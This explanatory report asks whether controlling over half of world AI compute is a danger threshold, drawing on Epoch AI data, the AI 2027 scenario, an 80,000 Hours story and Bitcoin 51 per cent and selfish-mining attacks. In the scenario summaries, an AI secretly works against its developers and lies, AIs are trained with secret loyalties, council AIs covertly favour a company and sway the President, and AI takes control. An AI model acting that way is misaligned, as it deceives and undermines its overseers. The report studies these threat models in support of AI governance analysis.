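# Majority control of world AI compute as a danger threshold

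## What AI compute is and what it means to control a share of it

AI compute is the processing capacity of the chips that companies and governments build or use mainly to train and run AI models. Some writers on AI and political power think that an actor with more than half of the world's AI compute is dangerous in a way that an ordinary market leader is not. This report calls that level the majority threshold. The actor may be a company, a government or a coalition, provided it can direct its compute to one purpose. Its compute share is its own AI compute divided by the world total, at a stated date and by a stated method of counting.

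Scenarios, forecasting questions and commentary use the figure of one half, but nobody appears to have published a derivation of it. Other commentators claim that control of compute now differs in kind from ordinary business concentration, but don't give the share at which the difference begins. For example, advocates of decentralised computing wrote in a Fortune commentary (2026) that control of compute has "stopped being a business concentration story".

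One reason to set the threshold at one half is that even a coalition of all other actors could not match the compute of an actor above it. An actor with share *s* has *s*/(1 − *s*) times as much compute as everyone else combined. This ratio is 0.67 at a share of 40 per cent, 1 at 50 per cent and 1.5 at 60 per cent. However, crossing one half may not change anything in practice, because the ratio rises smoothly, from 0.96 at 49 per cent to 1.04 at 51, and the rest of the world seldom pools its chips. An actor with 30 per cent could already have far more compute than any single rival.

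### Chips, data centres and what they do

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Leading examples are Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. A single chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022. Frontier models need many thousands of chips working together. Data centres house these chips and supply their power, cooling and connections. With these overheads, an AI data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips alone.

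The chips are used mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a very large body of examples until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Developers also use a good deal of compute on experiments that never become products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used about half of its compute for research and training and about half for inference in 2025, whereas research and training took the larger share in 2024.

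Compute limits how capable a model can be because, so far, developers have got better models by training with more of it. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that scores on reasoning and mathematics tests have risen with training compute for over a decade and across several orders of magnitude. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether the relationship will hold. Better software can also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. In late 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at roughly a tenth of the training cost. The paper argues that developers use such savings to train larger models and serve more users. This is a good reason to expect compute to keep mattering, but software still complicates comparisons of shares. Two actors with identical chips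 can differ in *effective* compute (compute multiplied by how efficiently their software uses it), which a count of chips does not measure.

The limit on how many copies of a model can run is more direct, because each copy takes up some capacity while it runs. If one copy occupied the equivalent of two H100s (a made-up figure), an actor with a million H100s could run 500,000 copies at once, and would have to stop some of them to free chips for training. As AI agents take on longer and more varied work, compute may become, in the institute's phrase, "directly convertible into many forms of cognitive labor". A share of compute would then resemble a share of the world's mental workforce. Most of the intuition behind the majority threshold seems to rest on this picture, which depends as much on running models as on training them.

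A buyer's share of compute matters as well as the amount because chips are scarce. If anyone could buy more chips at a steady price, a rival could match a large purchase with one of its own. At present it often cannot, because in the short run the chips one buyer gets are unavailable to others. According to Epoch AI's overview, the heads of most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading chips, and three companies make most of the specialised memory that goes into them.

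### Counting unlike chips

Chips differ too much in power for a simple count to mean a great deal. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which expresses any chip's performance relative to one Nvidia H100. The method set out in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is to take the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second, divide it by the H100's figure, and multiply the result by the number of chips:

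H100e = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The older A100 counts for about 0.32 H100e, based on Epoch AI's estimate that the 215,200 A100s Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2022 equal 67,855 H100e. If one owner had 100,000 A100s and a rival had 100,000 TPUv7s, they would have the same number of chips, but the first would have 32,000 H100e and the second 230,000, or 12 and 88 per cent of their combined compute.

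The choice of unit alone can determine whether a company's share exceeds half. Nvidia had designed roughly half of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but its chips provided over 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use.

The H100e measures theoretical performance, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. Real performance also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, which is especially important for running AI agents. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for that kind of inference grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6 times. If the danger depends on how many copies of an AI an actor can run, the actor's share in H100e may be well above or below the share that matters. The estimates are also far too imprecise to distinguish a 49 per cent share from 51 per cent, since most of Epoch AI's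 90 per cent confidence intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two.

A share also needs a denominator, and two are common. The *installed stock* is all AI chips either in existence or in operation at a given date. These two counts can differ because delivered chips may wait weeks or months before anyone switches them on. *New supply* is the AI compute that chipmakers add in a period, usually a year.

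### Owning, renting, hosting and having legal power

To say that an actor "has" some quantity of compute can mean at least four things.

The plainest form of control is owning the chips. The largest owners are the hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. Owners can decide whom to serve and what to charge, but much of their compute is contracted to other companies, sometimes competitors. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Meta has a large fleet of its own and also rents capacity from Google.

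The second kind of control is renting. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), own very little of the hardware they use. While a rental contract lasts, the tenant chooses which models to train and run, which is arguably the control that matters most. Rented chips count toward the developer's share in Epoch AI's figures for users, but toward the cloud company's share in its figures for owners. For example, Epoch AI attributes about a million H100e at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to Oracle, though the data centre serves OpenAI.

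The third kind of control is hosting, which means having the chips on one's territory. A host government has a say over land, permits and electricity, and in an extreme case it could send in the police. The fourth is legal power over the owner, which a government can have even when the owner's machines are in another country. Public debate in Canada has distinguished between these two kinds of control. A commentary in Tech Policy Press on the meaning of a "sovereign cloud" treats location in Canada, protection from foreign legal access and Canadian ownership as separate conditions, and a data centre can meet the first without meeting the other two.

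In June 2026, the US Commerce Department showed how far the fourth kind can reach when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company then disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied. *Anthropic’s AI shutdown and the risk to Canada’s data centres* says the order came in a letter on a Friday afternoon and the models were offline within hours, without a new law or a court case. It adds that the Cloud Act, a US statute, lets Washington compel American companies to hand over data wherever their servers are. These powers let a government stop a service and obtain data, but neither example involves a government taking over a company's chips and using them for its own purposes, which directing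 compute would require.

One data centre can involve all four kinds. The *Strategic Response Fund* statement from ISED, Canada's industry department, describes a new facility in Cambridge, Ontario, which the American cloud company CoreWeave is to build and operate. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, will be its anchor tenant, with up to $240 million of public money towards a $725 million project. The statement does not identify the owner of the chips, but it is probably CoreWeave.

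| Kind of control | Actor in the Ontario case | What the actor can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the chips | CoreWeave (probably) | Whom to serve when the contract ends, and whether to sell |
| Renting them | Cohere | Which models to train and run |
| Hosting them | Canada | Permits, power supply and local law |
| Legal power over the owner | United States | What the company must do or stop doing |

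Suppose that Cohere rents 10,000 H100e from CoreWeave in Canada. CoreWeave can count them as assets, Cohere can count them as working capacity, Canada can include them in its national total, and US officials can count them as belonging to a company under US jurisdiction. All four counts are correct, but adding them together would give 40,000. In Unpublished's *Cohere Is Canada’s Biggest AI Hope. Why Is It So American?* (2025), the head of a Calgary cloud firm focuses on the owner's nationality, calling it "just ridiculous" that the federal funding would flow to a US company.

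In another form of the table's fourth row, a government has power over the chips' supplier rather than their owner. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, still under construction, should reach about 2 million H100e in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. The likely owner is G42, an Emirati company, but Nvidia supplies the chips, and reported export agreements with the United States would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 of the most advanced ones a year. The US government could slow the project by blocking further chip exports, but it would have more difficulty recalling chips already installed.

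Different actors can control the same chips in different ways, so shares add up to 100 per cent only within one kind of control. If a company owned 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, both the company and the government with legal power over it would hold a majority at the same time. Anyone who says that an actor controls more than half needs to say which kind of control they mean and whether it would let the actor use the chips for a single purpose.

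### What "dangerous" means

The majority threshold also needs an account of the danger. A usable one comes from Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026). They take power to be an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist, a definition that they adapt from the sociologist Max Weber. Extreme concentration, in their sense, has three components:

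1. AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe.
2. The actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people severely.
3. The disempowerment becomes entrenched, in an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

Stead and Hobbs list three routes to power. The first, unequal access to hardware, is the one most directly tied to a large share of compute. The second is unequal access to the best AI systems, for instance after a sudden leap in one laboratory or through hacking. The third is an unequal ability to profit from AI, as when a government combines it with an existing security apparatus. The last two don't require a majority of the world's chips, so an actor with well under half of them could still meet the definition.

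Compute matters to the third component as well. Rulers and company heads have always needed officials, soldiers, workers and boards of directors, who could refuse to cooperate. Stead and Hobbs suggest that loyal AI systems might remove the need for these people, and with it the check that their refusal provides. How far this could go depends partly on how many copies of such systems an actor has enough compute to run. This depends on the amount of compute the actor controls rather than its share, because the number of copies needed to staff a ministry or an army does not change when the share moves from 49 to 51 per cent.

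The definition contains no cutoff. The paper puts Nvidia at 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and TSMC at around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors. Both shares are far above one half, but the paper does not treat them as extreme cases that have already arrived.

Nvidia has an ordinary market leader's power to raise prices, for which competition law has its own market-share cutoffs. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's chips carry a relatively high margin and so deliver less performance per dollar than some custom chips that other companies design. Higher prices cost buyers money, and poorer buyers may go without. Buyers can also look for alternatives, and companies such as Google and Amazon now design their own chips. Once Nvidia has sold a chip, it does not decide what the buyer runs on it. Stead and Hobbs count economic monopoly among the familiar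 forms of concentrated power and think it can be harmful, but it does not meet their definition when the people it hurts keep the means to contest it.

An owner who can refuse service has both kinds of power. Stead and Hobbs imagine an actor whose compute has become indispensable to governments and industries, and who uses it to dictate terms. Customers can pay a higher price, but money does not help much against a refusal if every other data centre is full. Here the size of the share does matter. If an owner with a share *s* of the world's compute turned its customers away, the other owners would have to expand by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*) to take them all in. They would have to expand by a third if the share were a quarter, and double if it were half.

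## The AI 2027 scenario: one company is given half of the world's compute

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is a forecast in the form of a story in which a company acquires half of the world's AI compute through government action. The story follows a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, until late 2027, and then splits into two endings. The company acquires the compute in the slowdown ending.

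By September 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human, and some staff suspect it is secretly working against them. The committee that oversees the company votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers then catch the model lying, shut it down and replace it with Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Agent-4 could make AI research 70 times faster, but Safer-1 makes it only 20 times faster. DeepCent is catching up, and the President wants to protect the American lead.

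The President responds by using the Defense Production Act, a US law on industry and national defence, to move other companies' chips to OpenBrain. He effectively shuts down the most ambitious AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sells OpenBrain most of their compute, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent. In return for places in the merged project, the other companies' leaders accept token payments for the chips and bring no lawsuits. White House officials had drafted this plan in August, and *AI 2027* acknowledges in a note that it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted.

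### Where the 50 per cent comes from

The 50 per cent figure is the amount of compute that Kokotajlo and colleagues think the government could gather quickly, not a danger line they propose. They put the US share at 70 per cent, but explain in a note that 20 points of it are scattered among small clusters, tied up in critical applications or too hard to secure. OpenBrain therefore gets 30 of the 50 points that other American companies hold. China has 10 per cent and the rest of the world has 20.

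These shares are consistent with one another. For example, OpenBrain's 50 per cent is five times DeepCent's 10 per cent, which matches its fivefold advantage in December. The starting figure also has some support in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, in which Dean (2025) expected the two or three largest developers to have 15 to 20 per cent each by the end of 2027, up from 5 to 10 per cent in early 2025. The supplement puts the world total at 100 million H100e by then, so the consolidation would take OpenBrain from about 20 million to about 50 million.

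The US total of 70 per cent is harder to reconcile with Dean's projected shares for American owners, which add up to 87 per cent. The gap may arise because foreign customers rent American-owned chips, which would count as American by owner but foreign by user. OpenBrain's 20 per cent also counts compute by user, since the company relies on a large cloud provider, and Dean expected the leading developer to own only about 6 per cent of the world's compute. One of the scenario's notes also seems to contain an error. It gives the project 100 million H100e in September 2027, which is Dean's figure for the whole world at the end of that year.

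In these round numbers OpenBrain does not quite pass the majority threshold. It has 50 million H100e and everyone else has 50 million.

### What the consolidation achieves and what it risks

In the story, the extra compute lets OpenBrain put safety first without losing the race. By February 2028 it has regained a small lead, which *AI 2027* attributes to its "massive compute advantage". Its AI agents are also disrupting the Chinese project, slowing its progress by 40 per cent, up from about 25 per cent in December. The American AI later bargains with its Chinese counterpart from a position of strength and secures most of the resources in space. The story ends with fair elections and great prosperity, but also with a world government under "obvious US control".

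The consolidation nearly causes a war. China's leaders fear that the American lead will become too large to overcome, and they consider fighting if they cannot get a mutual slowdown.

The other risk comes from inside the merged project, where a few executives and officials daydream about taking over the world. Kokotajlo and colleagues summarise the idea as "he who controls the army of superintelligences, controls the world". A small group could secretly train the AIs to be loyal to it, wait until the government and the public relied on them, then use them to take power. Nobody tries it, partly because they fear betrayal by their allies or by the AIs, and partly because secret loyalties are hard to maintain in a model whose reasoning people can read. As safeguards, the project requires a committee of executives and officials to approve changes to the AIs' instructions, and lets every member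 read the logs of the others' requests to the AIs.

These safeguards all limit who can give the AIs orders, not the number of chips. This suggests that AI 2027 treats command of very capable systems as the main danger, and the compute share as one thing that makes it worse. The scenario's other ending supports this reading. In it, OpenBrain races ahead with no such transfer of compute, an AI system wins the trust of the government and the armed forces, and humanity loses control altogether.

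*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a policy paper, warns that if governments gain more control over compute, companies and other powerful actors may try to use state power for their own ends. In *SE Gyges' response to AI-2027*, the critic SE Gyges reads the scenario in a similar way, as a variation on an OpenAI business plan, and remarks that having the government liquidate one's competitors is "extremely good for you". Kokotajlo and colleagues insist that they are making a forecast and hope that it does not come true. Gyges' point still holds for any real consolidation of compute, because the company that receives the chips has a strong incentive to argue that national security requires it.

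### Other published fractions

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, tells a second story, about a fictional company called Apex AI whose systems learn to do AI research as well as human scientists in 2029. The US government responds by placing all American AI development under a council. Apex obtains three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. In 2032 the President proposes to block a merger between Apex and another developer, Paradox AI, that would create a company "controlling 60% of compute used to train and run US AI systems". The council's AI systems, which quietly favour Apex, warn that the economy will collapse if the merger fails, and the merger is not blocked. By 2035 the executives are powerful enough to seize the council, but they no longer need to.

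The profile gives no reason for choosing 60 per cent, and the number matters little to the story. Apex already shapes the advice that the President receives about the merger, so its majority looks more like a result of its power than the source of it. The 60 per cent is also a share of the compute used by American AI systems, not of the world's compute. If those systems used 70 per cent of the world's compute, 60 per cent of that would be only 42 per cent of the world total.

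AI 2027 is the only one of these works that defends a fraction on grounds of power, and that fraction is an unspecified supermajority. Near the end of its slowdown story, the American and Chinese AIs agree to replace both countries' chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding systems. They need not replace every chip, because once "a supermajority of chips on both sides of the Pacific" has changed over, "attacking the other country would require winning a tough civil war first". This argument requires the treaty-abiding systems to have a comfortable margin of force over any rebels.

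| Work | Wording | What the fraction is for | Does it defend the number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, consolidation | "from 20% to 50%" | One company's share of world compute | Only as the amount that is practical to gather |
| *AI 2027*, treaty | "a supermajority of chips" | Chips that enforce a treaty | Yes, but it gives no figure |
| 80,000 Hours | "60% of compute" | A merged company's share of compute for US AI | No |

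*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns about "large concentrations of compute" but does not say how large. It judged in 2024 that control over compute was still "fairly widely distributed".

### The argument for one half

The argument that no coalition of rivals could match a majority holder also applies to labour. If everyone's models are equally good, each copy does the same amount of work, so an actor with more than half of the world's compute has more AI labour than everyone else combined.

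The idea of compute as a population of workers is older than *AI 2027*. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in the essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. He was comparing the copies with the human population, so he focused on their absolute number rather than the share of the world's compute they ran on.

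Dean later made a more detailed estimate for the end of 2027. A leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, on 6 per cent of its compute. If the company had 20 million H100e, the million copies would run on 1.2 million H100e, or about 0.8 copies per H100e.

Rounding this to one AI worker per H100e simplifies the arithmetic. Suppose the world has 20 million H100e and everyone uses all their compute to run equally good workers.

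| Leader's share | Leader's workers | Everyone else's workers | Leader's surplus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 9 million | 11 million | −2 million | 0.82 |
| 50% | 10 million | 10 million | 0 | 1.00 |
| 55% | 11 million | 9 million | +2 million | 1.22 |

Each percentage point of compute gives the leader 200,000 more workers and the others 200,000 fewer, so the gap changes by 400,000, whether the leader's share rises from 45 to 46 per cent or from 50 to 51. If each H100e ran ten workers, all the totals would be ten times as large and the ratios would stay the same. The only difference at one half is that the leader begins to outnumber the others combined. That would matter a great deal in a contest that the larger side wins outright, such as a vote, but hardly at all in one where a little more labour brings a little more success.

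There is also a case for using one half as a convention. People already know majorities from elections and shareholdings, so they can understand this threshold without a theory of AI. Governments that could not agree on whether 43 or 47 per cent was too much might settle on half because it stands out. Speed limits are similar, since nothing special happens to a car at exactly 50 kilometres an hour. But speed limits rest on evidence about how dangerous different speeds are, and nobody has comparable evidence for compute shares. A company with 48 per cent could also cite the convention as proof that it was harmless.

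### How far the premises hold

The argument assumes that a chip is worth as much to the leader as to its rivals. Let *r* be the useful work that the leader gets from each H100e, divided by what its rivals get. The leader then does more work than all of them together when its share *s* satisfies

*s* > 1 / (1 + *r*)

The threshold is half of the world's compute only if *r* is exactly 1. It drops to 40 per cent if the leader gets one and a half times as much from each chip as everyone else does, and rises to 67 per cent if it gets half as much.

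Nothing in *AI 2027* supports the assumption that companies have models of equal quality. In August 2027, American AI speeds up research by a factor of 25 and Chinese AI by a factor of only 10. When OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, its research multiplier falls by a factor of 3.5, although it loses no chips. That is a larger change than the consolidation makes to its compute, which rises by a factor of 2.5. 80,000 Hours describes how such gaps could grow if the first company to automate AI research uses each improvement to make the next one faster, but its profile also mentions that this feedback might fizzle out and let the others catch up. If models can differ this much, a company with far less than half of the compute could do more work than all its rivals combined, and a company with far more than half might still do less.

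The number of AI workers may grow in proportion to compute, but their achievements need not. In September 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million people thinking at a normal pace. Yet algorithms improve only about 50 times faster, because the AI researchers don't have enough compute for their experiments. Dean expected experiments to take about 35 per cent of a leading company's compute, several times what it would use to run the researchers themselves.

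AI 2027 does not have progress rise in fixed proportion to compute. In August, DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half the compute. By February 2028, OpenBrain has had five times DeepCent's compute since the consolidation, but its AI speeds up its research 200 times, compared with 150 times at DeepCent. Each multiplier is relative to the same company's pace without AI, so the true difference in pace could be larger than a third. These figures are guesses, but they show that the forecasters, who take compute very seriously, do not expect five times the chips to bring five times the progress.

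Diminishing returns of this kind would keep the threshold at half but make crossing it matter less. If results grew with the square root of the number of workers, as a hypothetical example, a leader with 55 per cent would achieve 1.11 times as much as a united opposition, compared with 1.22 times without diminishing returns.

Gyges goes further and calls the scenario's focus on compute "a distinct myopia". Gyges argues that if compute were always the main factor, the Chinese developer DeepSeek would not be prominent, and Llama 4, a model from the chip-rich company Meta, would be excellent. *AI 2027* answers the DeepSeek example by saying that brilliant human researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips, but by late 2027 AIs do all the research on both sides. That answer only works once research is fully automated, so Gyges has the stronger argument for any period before then.

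A company may be unable to redirect many of the chips it owns. Dean estimated that Google and Meta used only about 30 per cent of their AI compute to develop general AI in 2024, and most of the rest for recommendations to their users. As the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* indicates, most of the world's AI compute is used outside the leading developers. If a leader could free 30 per cent of its chips in a crisis and its rivals 60 per cent of theirs, the ratio *r* of these shares would be one half, and the leader would need two thirds of the world total to match its rivals' combined free compute.

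Small changes in how companies allocate their compute can outweigh the difference between holding a minority and a majority of it. For example, if the rivals of the leader with 45 per cent in the table above used 6 per cent of their compute to run AI workers, they would have 660,000 workers. The leader would have 720,000 if it used 8 per cent of its own compute.

Half of the world's compute is the right threshold only if all of the leader's rivals combine theirs, and some compute is too scattered for any coalition to use. In *AI 2027*, even the US government could not pool 20 per cent of the world total. If nobody could use that 20 per cent, the threshold would fall to 40 per cent, half of the remaining 80. If the rivals did not cooperate at all, the leader would need only more compute than the largest of them.

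OpenBrain's American competitors show how easily a coalition can fail to form. Before the consolidation, they have two and a half times OpenBrain's compute in total, and one and a half times counting only the part that is easy to gather, but they never pool it. In July 2027 they ask for regulations to slow OpenBrain down, but the President has already sided with OpenBrain, and in November they sell it their chips.

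## Majority attacks on blockchains: a system where one half is a real boundary

In a proof-of-work blockchain, the software has all of a large miner's rivals extending one shared record, so they act as a coalition without needing an agreement. An actor with more than half of the computing power can always beat that coalition. OpenBrain's competitors never formed one.

A blockchain is a public record of payments, grouped into blocks that each refer to the block before. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that introduced the currency, proposed using such a record to make payments without a bank. A dishonest person could try to spend the same coin twice, so the system needed a way to determine which payment came first. Nakamoto's solution was in effect a vote weighted by computing power.

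### How proof of work settles disputes

Participants called miners gather new payments into a candidate block and compete to solve a puzzle that can only be solved by trial and error. A miner changes a number in the block, runs the block through a function that returns a random-looking value (a hash), and repeats this until the hash falls below a target. The first miner to succeed publishes the block and collects new coins and fees. The *hashrate* is the number of attempts per second, and a miner with a tenth of the network's hashrate finds about a tenth of the blocks. In Bitcoin, a block appears every ten minutes on average, and the software adjusts the target to keep that pace as miners join and leave.

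Sometimes two miners publish competing blocks at nearly the same moment, and the record splits into two branches. Each miner builds on the block it received first until one branch pulls ahead. Then everyone switches to the branch with the most work behind it, normally the longest. The blocks on the losing branch become orphans. Their miners lose the rewards, and any payment that appears only in an orphan no longer counts.

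An attacker with enough hashrate can use this rule to take back a payment:

1. The attacker sends coins to an exchange, which credits them after a few more blocks.
2. Meanwhile the attacker secretly mines another branch that starts before the payment, and in which the same coins go to one of the attacker's own wallets.
3. The attacker sells the credited coins and withdraws the proceeds.
4. Once the secret branch is longer, the attacker publishes it. Every miner's software adopts it, and the payment to the exchange disappears.

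A majority can also ignore every block that others find, because its own branch will eventually outgrow theirs. The other miners, even with 49 per cent of the hashrate, would then add nothing to the record and earn nothing. The majority could keep any payment out of the record for as long as it stayed in control.

An attacker with most of the hashrate could not spend other people's coins. Spending requires a digital signature made with the owner's secret key, and no amount of hashrate helps to forge that signature. Users' computers also check each block and reject any that creates coins outside the rules. In *Bitcoin* (Liberty Street Economics, 2014), Rod Garratt and Rosa Hayes of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York therefore list only two ways a majority could manipulate the system: refusing to process payments and reversing its own.

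The computer scientist Ed Felten thought this list was too short. He argued in *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* (Princeton CITP, 2014) that a majority miner could impose new rules, such as a 5 per cent fee on every payment, by punishing anyone who resisted. Readers objected that users' software would reject coins created from nothing. That is true under the existing rules, but the coercion Felten described might persuade people to change their software.

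### Why the boundary falls at one half

Nakamoto treats the race between the two branches as a random walk. Let *q* be the attacker's share of the hashrate. Each new block belongs to the attacker with probability *q* and to the honest miners with probability 1 − *q*, so the attacker's deficit shrinks or grows by one block at a time. The probability that an attacker who is *z* blocks behind ever catches up is

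*P* = (*q* / (1 − *q*))^*z* if *q* is below one half, and *P* = 1 otherwise

To see why, let *x* be the probability that an attacker who is one block behind ever catches up. The attacker either finds the next block, with probability *q*, or falls two behind and must make up one block twice. This gives *x* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*x*², which has two solutions, 1 and *q*/(1 − *q*). The smaller one is the true probability. An attacker who is *z* blocks behind must make up one block *z* times, so this probability is raised to the power *z*.

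For an attacker six blocks behind, the results are:

- at *q* = 0.3, (0.3/0.7)^6 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent
- at *q* = 0.4, (0.4/0.6)^6 = 0.088, or 8.8 per cent
- at *q* = 0.5, (0.5/0.5)^6 = 1, or certainty

The boundary at one half is sharper the further behind an attacker starts. An attacker with 49 per cent of the computing power has a 79 per cent chance of making up six blocks, but only a 9 per cent chance of making up 60. With 50 per cent, success is certain in both cases.

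A real attacker has a better chance of success than in these figures, because the secret mining starts when the payment is made public, not after the recipient has waited for six blocks. Nakamoto models the number of blocks the attacker finds during the wait as a Poisson distribution with mean *zq*/(1 − *q*). The table gives the resulting risk to a recipient who waits for six blocks, and the wait needed to reduce it below one in a thousand.

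| Attacker's share | Chance of catching up from six blocks behind | Chance of reversing a payment after six blocks | Wait for a risk below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 5 blocks (50 minutes) |
| 30% | 0.6% | 13% | 24 blocks (4 hours) |
| 40% | 8.8% | 50% | 89 blocks (15 hours) |
| 45% | 30% | 77% | 340 blocks (57 hours) |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | No wait is long enough |

The last column gives the best reason to call one half a real boundary. Waiting long enough protects a recipient against any attacker with a minority, although the necessary wait becomes impractical well before the attacker's share reaches 50 per cent. No wait protects against an attacker who can keep a majority indefinitely.

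The size of the majority still affects how fast the attacker catches up. For every block that anyone finds, an attacker with share *q* gains an average of 2*q* − 1 blocks on the honest chain. Making up a six-block deficit would take about 300 blocks, or 50 hours, at 51 per cent, and about 30 blocks, or five hours, at 60 per cent. At exactly one half, the attacker is certain to catch up, but the average wait is infinite.

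### How a minority can take more than its share

Nakamoto's calculation concerns reversing payments. *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) showed that a group with less than half the hashrate can still profit by breaking the rules in another way, called selfish mining. The strategy suits a mining pool, a group of miners who combine their hashrate under one operator and divide the rewards to get a steadier income.

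When a selfish pool finds a block, it keeps the block secret and starts on the next one, while everyone else continues from the old public block. If the pool finds a second block before the others find any, it has a two-block lead. It waits until they come within one block of it, then publishes its longer branch, which orphans their recent blocks. Both sides waste work, but the honest miners waste proportionally more. The software then lowers the puzzle's difficulty to restore the normal pace of blocks, so the pool's larger share of the blocks becomes a larger income.

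The risk for the pool comes when it is only one block ahead and the others find a block. It publishes its own at once, and the two branches tie. Let γ (gamma) be the fraction of the other miners who then work on the pool's branch. Selfish mining pays when the pool's share *q* is above

(1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ)

If all the other miners stay on the honest branch, γ is 0 and the threshold is one third, the highest it can be. If they split evenly, γ is one half and the threshold is one quarter. Eyal and Sirer thought that a well-connected pool could bring γ close to 1 by planting many fake participants to spread its blocks first, and that almost any pool could then profit. To prevent this, they proposed that miners choose at random between tied branches, which would set γ at one half and the threshold at one quarter.

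Their model also gives the share of all rewards that a selfish pool of any size would collect:

*R* = (*q*(1 − *q*)²(4*q* + γ(1 − 2*q*)) − *q*³) / (1 − *q*(1 + (2 − *q*)*q*))

| Pool's share of hashrate | Share of rewards if γ = 0 | Share of rewards if γ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 27% | 33% |
| 40% | 48% | 53% |
| 45% | 65% | 68% |
| 49% | 90% | 90% |

With half of the mining power, the pool would collect all the rewards, but with 49 per cent it already collects about 90 per cent of them. The important change in rewards therefore comes well below a majority.

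Eyal and Sirer expected a selfish pool to grow until it had a majority, because each member earns more as the pool grows, so miners who care only about income should keep joining. techdecsec's *Colordag from always almost to almost always 50 percent selfish mining resilience* (2022) described every operating blockchain its authors knew of as still vulnerable, and pointed to stronger attacks discovered since. Yet researchers have rarely documented large-scale selfish mining, and Bitcoin has not collapsed in the way Eyal and Sirer's model predicted.

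### GHash.io: a majority that did not attack

Bitcoin's best-known majority belonged to GHash.io, a pool that attracted miners by charging no fees. In January 2014 its share reached 42 per cent. According to CoinDesk (2014), the pool temporarily stopped accepting new independent mining facilities, many miners left, and its share fell within a day. GHash.io also promised to stay below 40 per cent. SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014) reported that it broke this promise in June.

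*In GHash Bitcoin Trusts*, a post on the blog Hacking, Distributed from 13 June 2014, reported that GHash.io had reached 51 per cent over 12 hours. The post dismisses luck by appealing to the law of large numbers, but 12 hours is only 72 blocks, and a pool with a true share of 45 per cent would find at least 37 of them about one time in six. Another post on the same blog put GHash.io at 55 per cent for almost 22 hours, which is harder to put down to luck.

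The pool does not appear to have used its majority to reverse payments or shut out rivals. However, it had already cheated with a smaller share. Hacking, Distributed describes how GHash.io's hashrate was used to cancel losing bets and keep winning ones at a gambling site that accepted payments before any block confirmed them.

The pool had a financial reason not to attack. Garratt and Hayes estimated in November 2014 that a pool with 51 per cent would take in $734,400 a day and spend about $300,000 on electricity. An attack that ruined confidence in Bitcoin would end that income. Felten accepted this argument but still thought the majority harmful, because the community makes decisions by consensus and it is "difficult to negotiate with a guy who is holding a doomsday device".

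Felten also discussed the argument that GHash.io only led a coalition. The pool's members supplied the hashrate in return for a share of the winnings, and they could leave. Felten did not find this fully reassuring, because a pool that stole from other users could use some of the proceeds to keep its members.

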